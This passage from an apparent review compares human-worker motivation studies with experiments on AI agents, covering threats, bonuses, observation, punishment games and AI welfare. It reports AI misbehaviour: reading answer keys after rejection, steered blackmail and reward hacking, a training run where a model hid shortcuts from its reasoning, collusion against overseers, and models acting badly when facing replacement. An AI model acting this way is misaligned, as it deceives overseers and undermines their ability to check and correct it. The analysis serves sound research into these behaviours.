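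A model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next, but many AI agents now write notes for later sessions to read. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked models to write such notes, then gave them to new sessions with easy work. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New sessions given notes about repeated rejection still gave more critical answers, on average, than those given notes about easy work.

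This differs from a worker's memory of bad treatment, because the whole effect came from a text that anyone could read, edit or delete. A note that a person had made up about the same conditions might have had the same effect. One practical risk is that companies may not read notes that AI agents write only for themselves.

Hall and colleagues measured the models' attitudes but not the quality of the summaries the models wrote. They suggest that models with such attitudes might shirk or sabotage their work, but leave this for later research. Even in people, stated attitudes are a poor substitute for measuring performance. In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider experiment, workers said that control by a human employer lowered their motivation, yet they placed more sliders correctly when controlled.

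### Threats and trust in a debugging task

Some programmers threaten AI agents in the hope of getting better work. One collection of such prompts has more than 13,000 stars, a sign of users' approval, on the code-sharing site GitHub. WUJI (2026), in *Trust Over Fear*, tested this approach on nine tasks based on real faults in a program of about 3,000 lines. Claude Sonnet 4 did all nine tasks five times under each of three conditions: no motivational wording, a prompt that expressed trust, and a prompt that contained threats such as "Deliver excellence or be replaced." The table shows the average totals for a run of nine tasks. Hidden problems are those the task description did not mention.

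| | No motivational wording | Trust | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken to investigate | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Problems found that the task described | 30.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| Hidden problems found | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The model found 25 percent more hidden problems with the trust prompt than with no motivational wording, while threats made no significant difference to any measure. The improvement may not be due to trust alone, because the trust prompt also contained a five-step method for finding faults and advice on looking for patterns and handling uncertainty. The threatening prompt included a demand for thoroughness but no explanation of how to achieve it. An experimenter could separate the effect of trust from that of the method by putting the same method into a threatening prompt.

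The evidence that trust worked better than threats is also thin. Each prompt was run only five times, and a rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that the gap of 5.8 hidden problems between the two could easily be chance. The gap in investigation steps is more convincing. WUJI also created the trust prompt and decided which problems counted as hidden.

In an earlier round with one run per task, trust seemed to make the model search more deeply but less widely. It found more hidden problems, 51 against 32, but apparently fewer obvious ones, 33 against 39. (WUJI calls 33 and 39 totals, but a total of 33 could not include 51 hidden problems.) The narrower search did not recur in the larger study, where the trust prompt led the model to find more problems of both kinds.

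### Promised bonuses and extra resources

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) compared promises of pay with real changes in the resources available to a model. The experiment used 60 tasks whose answers a computer could check, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and the rest used one that included the words "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success."

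Su also varied the resources given to the models. In the basic version, a small model had one attempt at each task. In the generous version, more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger allowance for reasoning, and any failed task got a second attempt with feedback. The table also gives the average number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Solved, neutral prompt | Solved, bonus prompt | Tokens, neutral prompt | Tokens, bonus prompt |
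|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic resources | 54 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 823 | 879 |
| Generous resources | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 1,103 | 1,062 |

Promising a bonus had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). It also had no consistent effect on the number of tokens, which may be a rough measure of effort. The number rose by 7 percent in one version and fell by 4 percent in the other.

However, this test could have detected only a very large effect. The model solved nearly all the tasks of three of the four kinds under every condition, which left only 15 scheduling tasks with room for improvement. It solved 9 of these with the neutral prompt and basic resources. With the generous version it solved all 15, and even that difference was only just significant (p = 0.03). If the model had solved 14 with the bonus prompt, the result would have missed the usual 5 percent threshold. Su also ran each task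 only once under each condition.

The extra resources clearly helped, but they were not an incentive in the usual sense, because a stronger model would have solved more tasks whether or not anyone described the change as a reward. The generous version also cost nearly five times as much to run, so it would make sense only for tasks where failure was expensive.

Su argues that a promise in a prompt isn't an incentive. By his definition, an incentive must (1) be set by the employer and observable to the AI agent, (2) depend on verified results, and (3) change what the agent can do or gain. A larger budget for the next task could meet all three conditions if the agent had to earn it, but a bonus it can never spend fails the third. Su tested earned budgets only in a simulation where he had programmed the worker to respond to incentives, so the simulation cannot show that real models would.

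### Politeness

Polite wording has had similarly weak effects. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, gave two OpenAI models 198 difficult science questions and asked each question 100 times with each wording. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question."

The wording sometimes made a large difference on individual questions. GPT-4o's success rate was about 61 percentage points higher with one wording on one question, and about 63 points higher with the other wording on another. Across all the questions, these differences mostly canceled out. When a question counted as passed if the model answered correctly in most attempts, the smaller model did about 6 points better with "Please," while GPT-4o did about 4 points better with the order, though GPT-4o's gap could be due to chance.

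The large differences on single questions do not show that politeness caused them. Any small change of wording might have changed the same answers, and Meincke and colleagues did not report a question-by-question comparison of two equally polite prompts. Removing an instruction about how to format the answer had a clearer effect. It reduced the share of questions that the models answered correctly every time by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for the smaller model. Both models date from 2024 and lack the extended reasoning of newer ones, so current models might respond differently.

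### Telling models that someone is watching

Monitoring in the human experiments usually came with a penalty. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) tested the effect of only telling language models that somebody was observing. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The researchers measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

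| What the prompt said | Rise in vocabulary ratio | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Someone is observing and evaluating | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is observing and evaluating | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the audience, but nobody is evaluating | 17.7% | 1,239 |

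The only significant difference in vocabulary was between the first and last rows, whose prompts both mention researchers but differ in whether the researchers evaluate the debate. The order of the rows suggests that the model used a wider vocabulary when the prompt described closer scrutiny, but the difference between observed and unobserved sessions was not significant. The difference between human and automated observers was not significant either, although Covas and Hidalgo Toledo take it as partial evidence that the observer's identity matters. Messages for a passive audience were clearly longer, but only by about 3 percent.

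Covas and Hidalgo Toledo repeated four conditions in a second set of sessions and report almost identical averages, with three of the four matching to a tenth of a percentage point. Separate groups of 20 sessions with this much variation would normally differ by a percentage point or two, so the repetition is weaker support for the results than it appears.

The researchers read through the debates and found the arguments equally sophisticated in all conditions, although observed sessions used more numbered lists and headings. Since a varied vocabulary does not in itself make the work better, observation seems to have changed the models' style more than their effort. The models were also debating the nature of AI and were told in the prompt that observers would judge how they represented themselves. Observation might affect a debate on tax policy or a programming task differently.

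### A manager with the power to punish

Researchers can use games to measure how much a model gives up, at least in points. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play a game in which each model received 20 tokens a round (game money, not pieces of text) and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the five. Each contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.32 to the model that contributed it. The prompt told the models to maximize their own earnings, so a model that followed it strictly would contribute nothing.

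In some groups, one model acted as manager. It could see what each member had contributed and spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, with each token taking 3 from the target. A member who kept all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gained 20 × 0.68, or 13.6. The manager could more than cancel that gain by spending 5 tokens, which took away 15. Its budget was therefore large enough to deter two free riders a round, but not all four of the other members.

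Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 cooperated 16 percent of the time without a manager and 100 percent of the time with a manager who could punish it. But the groups with a manager could also send messages, and the groups that cooperated 16 percent of the time could not. A separate experiment allows a fairer comparison because it let groups communicate without a manager. The table shows how often two models contributed anything.

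| | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager | 16% | 0% |
| No messages, no manager (second run) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Communication accounts for nearly all of the increase. Adding a manager raised Grok's cooperation by 5 percentage points and changed Qwen's by −6 to +14 points, depending on how the group chose its manager.

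Even these small differences are uncertain, because each setting had only five trials and the results varied widely between runs. The two runs without messages or a manager had the same rules, but Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in the first and 55.5 percent in the second, while DeepSeek cooperated 64 percent of the time in the first and 97 percent in the second. With an elected manager, Qwen cooperated between 88.5 and 96.5 percent of the time when the prompt added a sentence about whether the other players were humans or machines, well above the range in the table.

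Mixed groups provide better evidence that a manager helps. Seyedin and colleagues formed six groups, each with five different models that could send messages. With an elected manager, every group cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, the rates ranged from 80.5 to 99.5 percent and averaged about 88 percent. Nearly all of the drop occurred in the five groups that included Qwen. The unmanaged groups had only two trials each, but the difference is much larger than in the groups made up entirely of identical Grok models.

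It is less clear that fear of punishment made the difference. In another test, one model managed four workers that ran on a different model. No manager spent anything on punishments or rewards, yet Qwen workers cooperated more than 90 percent of the time. The threat may have been enough, as it would be for a worker who was sure that failing to cooperate would be punished. But the manager also played and sent messages, and a single cooperative partner with no power to punish or reward might have had the same influence. When four copies of Claude played with one Qwen and no manager, the group cooperated 99.5 percent of the time.

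Counting any contribution as cooperation also hides differences in how much the models gave. Without messages or a manager, Claude contributed in every round but gave only half of its tokens. With public messages it gave all of them, but a manager who checked only whether workers had contributed would have missed the increase.

Telling models who the other players were had little effect. Five of the six models cooperated 96 to 100 percent of the time whether the prompt described the others as humans, AI systems, a mixture or unknown. Masella and colleagues found that people react more strongly to control by outsiders. The model results do not show that models differ from people in that respect, because the models cooperated almost all the time and the description had little room to change their behavior.

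Seyedin and colleagues also varied the manager's pay. When the job came with 5 extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had made no private deals before, began to offer favors for votes. GPT-4o made no such offers with or without the extra pay. The extra pay thus led some models to compete for the job, but not necessarily to do it better.

### Paying to help another model

Models in the punishment game were told to maximize their earnings, but no one checked whether they understood the payoffs. Malenfant (2026) did check in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which uses a game about unrewarded effort. Each of two AI agents chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only its partner can find out which one. The partner can either answer an easy question for a private reward of 0.35 points or give up that reward and pay a fee *k* to identify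 the unsafe option and warn the agent.

In the most controlled version, a script played the partner, and a warning guaranteed success worth 1 point to the pair. The model being tested received a share α of that point. Compared with answering the easy question, checking the danger therefore earned it

α − 0.35 − *k*

With a fee of 0.10, a selfish model should check only if its share is more than 45 percent. Checking is worthwhile for the pair as a whole whenever 0.35 + *k* is less than 1, so at low shares it can benefit the pair but lose the model points. This resembles discretionary effort in a human job, where the worker makes the effort and the employer gets most of the benefit.

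Malenfant tested five models on 3,015 decisions each, varying the fee and the share. The table shows how often three of them checked when checking would lose 0.05 points, break even or gain 0.05 points.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the selfish worker in standard theory, but Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 98 percent of the decisions where checking lost it points, and Opus did so in 46 percent. Fable and Opus both identified the better-paid choice every time they were asked, so they understood the payoffs. In explaining their decisions, they sometimes wrote that checking would lose them points but that keeping the partner from an unsafe choice took priority.

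The wording of the game may explain some of this generosity, because developers train models to care about safety and the game described the information as a hidden danger. Opus also checked much more often over the full range of losses (46 percent) than when the loss was only 0.05 points (15 percent), although someone helping out of kindness would usually help less as the loss grew. A version in which the warning only earned the partner extra points would test whether the models would still give up points to help.

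Fable's generosity also disappeared in the full game, in which a second copy of the model replaced the scripted partner. Fable checked 56 percent of the time when the fee was zero, 6 percent when it was 0.15 and never when it was 0.40. Sol still checked 99 percent of the time at a fee of 0.15. Ranking these models by generosity would therefore give opposite orders in the two versions of the game. In the full game, each copy also depended on the other to discover its own danger, so a check no longer guaranteed success.

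Models also differ greatly in other games. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason, came closer to maximizing its payoff.

Payoffs affected behavior far more in Malenfant's game than the promised bonus did in Su's test, probably because the payoffs were part of the problem the model had to solve. A model that calculates which option earns more can choose differently when its share changes. A promised bonus gives no information about which calendar slot is free, so it can help only by making the model work harder, and Su found no sign that it did. A model's response to payoffs in a game is therefore weak evidence that paying it, or promising to, would improve its ordinary work.

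### Payoffs that exist only in words

None of the models in these games could keep or spend what they earned. Neither could the students whom Ziegelmeyer and colleagues asked to make hypothetical choices. Control looked more harmful when the choices were hypothetical, probably because the students could be generous without giving up any money. This applies even more strongly to models, which have never had points worth keeping.

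A model that never contributes because the prompt tells it to maximize points is also following an instruction, so the result is little evidence of what it would do if the prompt didn't mention earnings. Researchers who use such games to predict how AI agents will behave at work need to know which results come from the payoffs and which come from the instruction to maximize them.

*Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022) describes an early attempt to give a model real stakes. An OpenAI model played hundreds of trust games with a human experimenter, in which it decided whether to rely on the human. The model trusted the human more often when it faced actual incentives than when the choice was hypothetical, but the size of the stakes made no apparent difference. A person would usually be more careful when they could lose more money, so the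 model may have been responding to being told the game was real rather than to anything it could gain or lose.

### How to repeat the minimum-effort game with a model

No one appears to have published a direct replication of Falk and Kosfeld's game, or of the gift-exchange game, with a language model as the worker. *The AI Agent's Dilemma*, by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu (2025), comes close. It uses a game with trust, incentive and bonus contracts like those that Fehr, Klein and Schmidt offered to students in Munich. A replication would be cheap to run but difficult to interpret, since the published experiments are probably in the models' training text. If a model gave less when the employer set a minimum, it might only be reproducing the published result.

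*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows how to detect whether a model is repeating published results from memory. Bin Tareaf ran twelve openly available models through five well-known games, then changed the payoffs so that the famous result no longer earned the most points. In the ultimatum game, for example, he promised players 40 points for rejecting an offer, so they would earn more by rejecting anything lower. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Another set its minimum where people in the original experiments usually do, as if repeating the published result.

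Small changes in presentation also affected some models. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of 71 such comparisons showed a clear effect, but a researcher who used one layout could not know whether their model was sensitive to it. In a game where members contributed to a shared pool, most models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did by the end. Bin Tareaf concludes that such experiments can support only exploratory claims about how people behave. His models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the most capable models may do better.

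A good replication of the minimum-effort game would therefore need several versions. Some would reverse the order of the options and replace "employer" and "control" with neutral words. Others would impose the minimum by random draw, which should hardly offend a worker who reacts to distrust. Another could pay the worker 1.5 points for every point transferred. The worker would then lose points by transferring less in protest, so a model that still transferred less under control would probably be copying the published pattern.

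Even a careful replication would measure only points in a game. A more useful experiment would vary the same working conditions as Hall and colleagues did, but use tasks that a computer can check, like Su's, and make them hard enough that models often fail. Hall and colleagues had about 1,840 sessions with repeated rejection and as many without it. With that many attempts under each condition, a gap as small as the one Su found between the neutral and bonus prompts (90.0 against 86.7 percent) would be about three times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

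## Whether findings about human workers apply to trained AI systems

An experiment might show that a model puts in less effort when an employer controls it, without showing that it does so for the same reasons as a human worker. The reasons matter because they determine the remedy. A good explanation of the controls might restore the effort of a worker who was offended by them, but it might have no effect on a model that had only learned to avoid a penalty.

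### Exit, pay, memory and motives

An AI agent resembles an unfree worker in some respects and neither kind of worker in others.

| | Free worker | Unfree worker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Can refuse or quit | Risks punishment by refusing or fleeing | Can decline some requests but cannot leave its developer |
| Pay | Wages | Food and rest, sometimes wages or earlier release | Nothing it can keep or spend |
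| Memory | Remembers past treatment | Remembers past treatment | Usually nothing between sessions, apart from saved notes |
| Origin of motives | Upbringing and experience | Upbringing and experience | Training, which the developer largely controls |

An AI agent is like a coerced worker in that it cannot quit, but coercion works on people by hurting them or making escape worse, and nobody knows whether anything an employer does can hurt an AI agent. Higher pay also cannot work as it does in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, where workers put in effort to avoid losing a well-paid job, because an agent that earns nothing has no such job to lose.

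An insulted worker can still be careless months later, but a model could carry that effect into a new session only through notes from an earlier one. Bad treatment could also affect later models if developers train them on records of it.

The largest difference between human workers and trained AI systems is where their motives come from. Employers can choose whom to hire, and slaveholders could choose whom to buy, but neither created the motives of the people they chose. A developer who finds that a model reacts badly to control can try to train the reaction away. Developers can also create such a reaction by accident, because much of their training text comes from people.

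### The argument by analogy

The case for applying the human findings to AI agents needs four premises:

1. AI agents have discretion that nobody can fully check.
2. They represent their treatment as fair or unfair, trusting or distrustful.
3. These representations change how hard they try or how well they cooperate.
4. Training does not remove the reaction.

If all four premises are true, a company that threatens or closely restricts its AI agents will lose some of the work it cannot check. But someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

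### Whether anyone can check everything

Developers can record every step an AI agent takes, read its written reasoning, rerun the task and have a second model inspect the result. Supervisors of human workers have never had such tools, so an AI agent might seem to have hardly any discretion.

A record of what an AI agent did does not show what it could have done. In WUJI's debugging tasks, many of the faults did not appear in the instructions. An employer who does not know that a fault exists cannot tell that nobody looked for it. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* adds that a company running thousands of AI agents in different jobs can see little of how each job affects them.

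Using a second model to check the first helps only if the second reports honestly. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that safety methods of this kind fail if the two models cooperate against their overseers. Concern for another model's welfare might encourage such cooperation, though nobody has shown this connection in current models. Even without that connection, the premise about discretion is the easiest to accept.

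### Whether models represent distrust

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models represent how well things are going for them. It uses "functional welfare" to mean behavior that varies with this representation and resembles the signs of high or low welfare in people and animals. The term leaves open whether the model feels anything. In one study it cites, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a "pain direction" in 25 models. This is a pattern of internal activity that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work.

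However, a model could represent failure without representing distrust. The best-supported explanations of control aversion in people require a belief that someone chose to control them and could have done otherwise. A pattern that responds to rejected work does not show that the model believes this about the person who rejected it.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide better evidence, in *Social Priors*, that models distinguish bad intentions from bad outcomes. They trained copies of the openly available model Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. All the documents were based on the same 1,625 scenarios and differed mainly in people's motives. They trained one copy on documents in which users mostly wanted to help others (the "prosocial" model) and another on documents in which users mostly wanted to exploit others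 (the "antisocial" model).

Each model then moved first in a trust game like Fehr and Rockenbach's, with $10 in game money and no fines. In the rounds below, the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges, in which the other player had returned either a good share or very little. In some rounds, a random device set the amount returned. The table shows the average number of dollars sent.

| Who decided the return | Earlier returns | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
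|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Good | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant | Good | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device | Good | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person | Poor | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device | Poor | 5.4 | 7.2 |

After poor returns, the antisocial model sent almost nothing when a person would decide the return, but most of its money when a device with the same record would. A second model, OLMo, showed a smaller gap, sending $1.50 when a person would decide and $3.50 when a device would. Similarly, Falk and Kosfeld's workers were less bothered by a required minimum when their employer had not chosen it.

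The antisocial model also sent much less than the prosocial model to an AI user with a good record. Both models predicted a return of about $15 if they sent everything, so a lower forecast does not explain the difference. Masella and colleagues found something similar in people, who reacted more strongly to control by outsiders even when they had expected it.

These results concern trust between players, and no employer imposed any control. Because the model always moved first, the experiment does not show how a model reacts when somebody distrusts it. The effect of the antisocial documents also depends on which model is used for comparison. When they had no record to use, both trained versions of Qwen sent strangers more than the original model did.

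Training on users' motives also shifted the models' beliefs about how users treat AI assistants, about AI companies and about safety training. Beliefs about users shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training text. Unlike workers, who learn to expect distrust mainly from their employers, a model may learn to expect it from articles about people it has never dealt with.

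The training also affected cooperation. Kumar and colleagues had groups of five AI agents share a resource that would run out if they took too much. All 15 groups with one antisocial agent and four ordinary ones exhausted the resource, while 14 of the 15 groups with a prosocial agent kept it going.

### Whether the representation changes behavior

Researchers can steer a model by directly strengthening a pattern in its internal activity. In experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) that Jhaveri and colleagues cite, steering a model toward desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22 to 72 percent. It also raised the rate of reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task, from 5 to 70 percent. Steering toward pain raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4 percent to 25–75 percent, even when the model gained nothing from the harm. Steering just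 as strongly toward fear did not have this effect.

A manager can't steer a model through ordinary treatment, though. In the pain study, the models never chose the harmful option without steering, even when the text they read had activated the pain pattern. Threats and promised bonuses have also had little detectable effect on models' work in experiments that varied only the prompt.

Jhaveri and colleagues answer this objection with an experiment that changed only how a model was treated. They repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Its signs of frustration rose on several measures, and it became more likely to break rules. The rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points.

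Frustration may not have caused the cheating. A model also learns from rejection that its own answers are not being accepted, which gives it a reason to look for others even if it is calm. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model that a faulty grader was rejecting good answers at random. The cheating also differs from the response of Falk and Kosfeld's offended workers, who gave less, because a model that reads the answer key is still trying to succeed.

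A study of beliefs about the self comes closer to withheld effort. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Some models were trained on reactions that reflected a belief that one is incapable, and others on reactions to the same events that reflected a belief that one is capable. On factual questions they were able to answer, the "incapable" models replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as the "capable" ones. Models trained on reactions that reflected a belief that one is worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

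The belief spread well beyond the training examples and remained when the researchers gave the model another role. Emotionally neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect. The result resembles Bénabou and Tirole's explanation of control, in which workers lose motivation because they take supervision as a sign that they are bad at the job.

However, Wu and colleagues changed the models' weights and did not study treatment by an employer, so harsh management within a session might not produce the same belief. The more plausible danger is that a developer trains a model on transcripts in which earlier models apologized for their incompetence after repeated rejection.

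### What training can remove

Retraining has removed at least one model's frustration under rejection, whereas an employer who has offended a worker may have no way to undo it. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), whose work Jhaveri and colleagues discuss, achieved this in Gemma with a small amount of training on preferred answers. Jhaveri and colleagues instead trained Gemma on its own narrated solutions, which lowered both frustration and rule-breaking, even when the retrained model received the same history of rejection as the original. More generally, Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

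Defenders of the analogy can reply that training may hide a reaction or leave its causes in place. Berg and Kaiser (2026), as cited by Jhaveri and colleagues, found that the patterns for good and bad states in OLMo barely changed as its developers trained it to be an assistant. In one version, these patterns had almost no influence on the model's choices at first but gained some during preference training. So the kind of training that made Gemma's responses calmer can also strengthen the link between such patterns and behavior.

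In Gemma, rule-breaking fell along with the signs of frustration, so the reply is not enough to defend the premise as it stands. A more defensible premise is that training does not reliably remove the reaction unless developers look for it. Many developers would miss it, because safety tests usually start with a fresh session. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend that testers first put the model through a run of successes or failures.

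### Three causes of a human-like reaction

A model could behave like a resentful worker for three reasons, only one of which requires the model to have something to lose.

| Cause | Why the behavior appears | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Real interests | Control harms something that matters to the model | Removing the harm, however the prompt describes it |
| Imitation | The situation resembles human accounts of bad jobs | Different wording or training text |
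| Optimization against a penalty | Training favors whatever avoids the penalty | A different penalty |

Real interests are the hardest to establish, because a model trained on human writing would produce much the same complaints without having any. Hall, Imas and Nguyen attribute their results to imitation, and experiments by Kumar's and Wu's groups show that text can easily change a model's apparent attitudes. One sign of imitation would be complaints that make no sense for a model, such as complaints about tiredness or unpaid overtime. Imitation can still harm an employer, because a model playing a saboteur can delete the same files as a model with a grievance.

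Google found a clear case of optimization against a penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less but did not take fewer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed figures from Google's safety report:

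- Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The model did not mention about 11 of the original 100, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number of unmentioned shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

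This was a small run and not part of any production model's training. But in a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first run.

A manager who saw the same pattern in an employee would suspect resentment or fear, but neither is needed to explain it here. Training strengthens whatever earns a higher score, and the model scored higher when it didn't mention a shortcut than when it admitted taking one. People also move their effort or their mistakes to places where nobody checks, sometimes from resentment and sometimes just because they benefit. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader helped, but treating the model more kindly would not have. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

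### Whether good treatment and safety conflict

According to *AI Welfare*, MINT Research's review of recent work, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) showed in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that the two can conflict in a systematic way. Developers keep AI systems safe by confining, monitoring and modifying them and by shutting them down, and each of these could harm a system that has welfare.

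Adrià Moret similarly argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that restricting AI systems' behavior and training them with reinforcement learning (reward and penalty) could harm them in the near future. He says that preventing this harm partly conflicts with safety, and he tentatively proposes three policies to reduce the harm. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tests such trade-offs in models and reports that making them more subordinate to human authority, to reduce the risk of catastrophe, also makes them easier to misuse. Obedience can therefore create a safety risk even if models have no welfare.

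Robert Long, one of the three who described the tension, also argues in *Understand, align, cooperate* that safety and welfare mostly support each other. He accepts that the two sometimes conflict but worries that people who see only conflict will overlook measures that help both. AI systems with no way to cooperate may hide, escape or fight, much as coerced workers do. Eleos AI's *Research priorities for AI welfare* accordingly favors measures that also serve safety, such as ways for people to communicate and cooperate with AI systems.

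*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, includes another argument for harmony, which is that a system needs less confinement and coercion if it already wants what its developers want. This depends on how well the training works. In an interview, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours told Long that near-perfect alignment seemed unrealistic to her, and he agreed that he was not predicting it. Even successful training would leave open whether it is acceptable to create a being that wants to serve, which philosophers call the willing-servant problem.

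Others think no welfare is at stake. Mustafa Suleyman, who headed Microsoft's AI division at the time, wrote in August 2025 that there was no evidence of conscious AI and that work on model welfare was premature and dangerous. Jhaveri and colleagues' recommendation doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because they suggest watching for frustration to predict bad behavior. If their results hold up, a developer who thinks models feel nothing still has a reason to avoid pointless rejection.

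Much of the disagreement depends on what "good treatment" means. Explaining to a model why its answer was wrong takes little effort and leaves every safeguard in place, so all sides could accept it. Ending surveillance or giving a model the right to refuse retraining would remove protections that developers may need. The human evidence gives more support to measures like explanation, since people objected less to control when they could see a good reason for it.

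### What developers do

Anthropic published its first model welfare assessment in May 2025, as part of the system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. That August it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. One reason it gave for these commitments was safety, because some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

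These measures give a model a narrow form of exit and make retirement less final, but they leave monitoring, restrictions and retraining in place. They also barely address everyday work, where a company using Claude can still repeatedly reject Claude's answers without explanation.

Anthropic's welfare assessments have also produced evidence about safety. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, testers asked the model to prove an inequality that could not be proved. A pattern associated with desperation grew stronger with each failed attempt, then dropped sharply when the model settled on a trivial shortcut. The pattern may have helped cause the shortcut, or may only have tracked how badly the proof was going. Either way, developers could use it as a warning that a model is about to cheat, even when there is no sign of this in the model's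 written reasoning.
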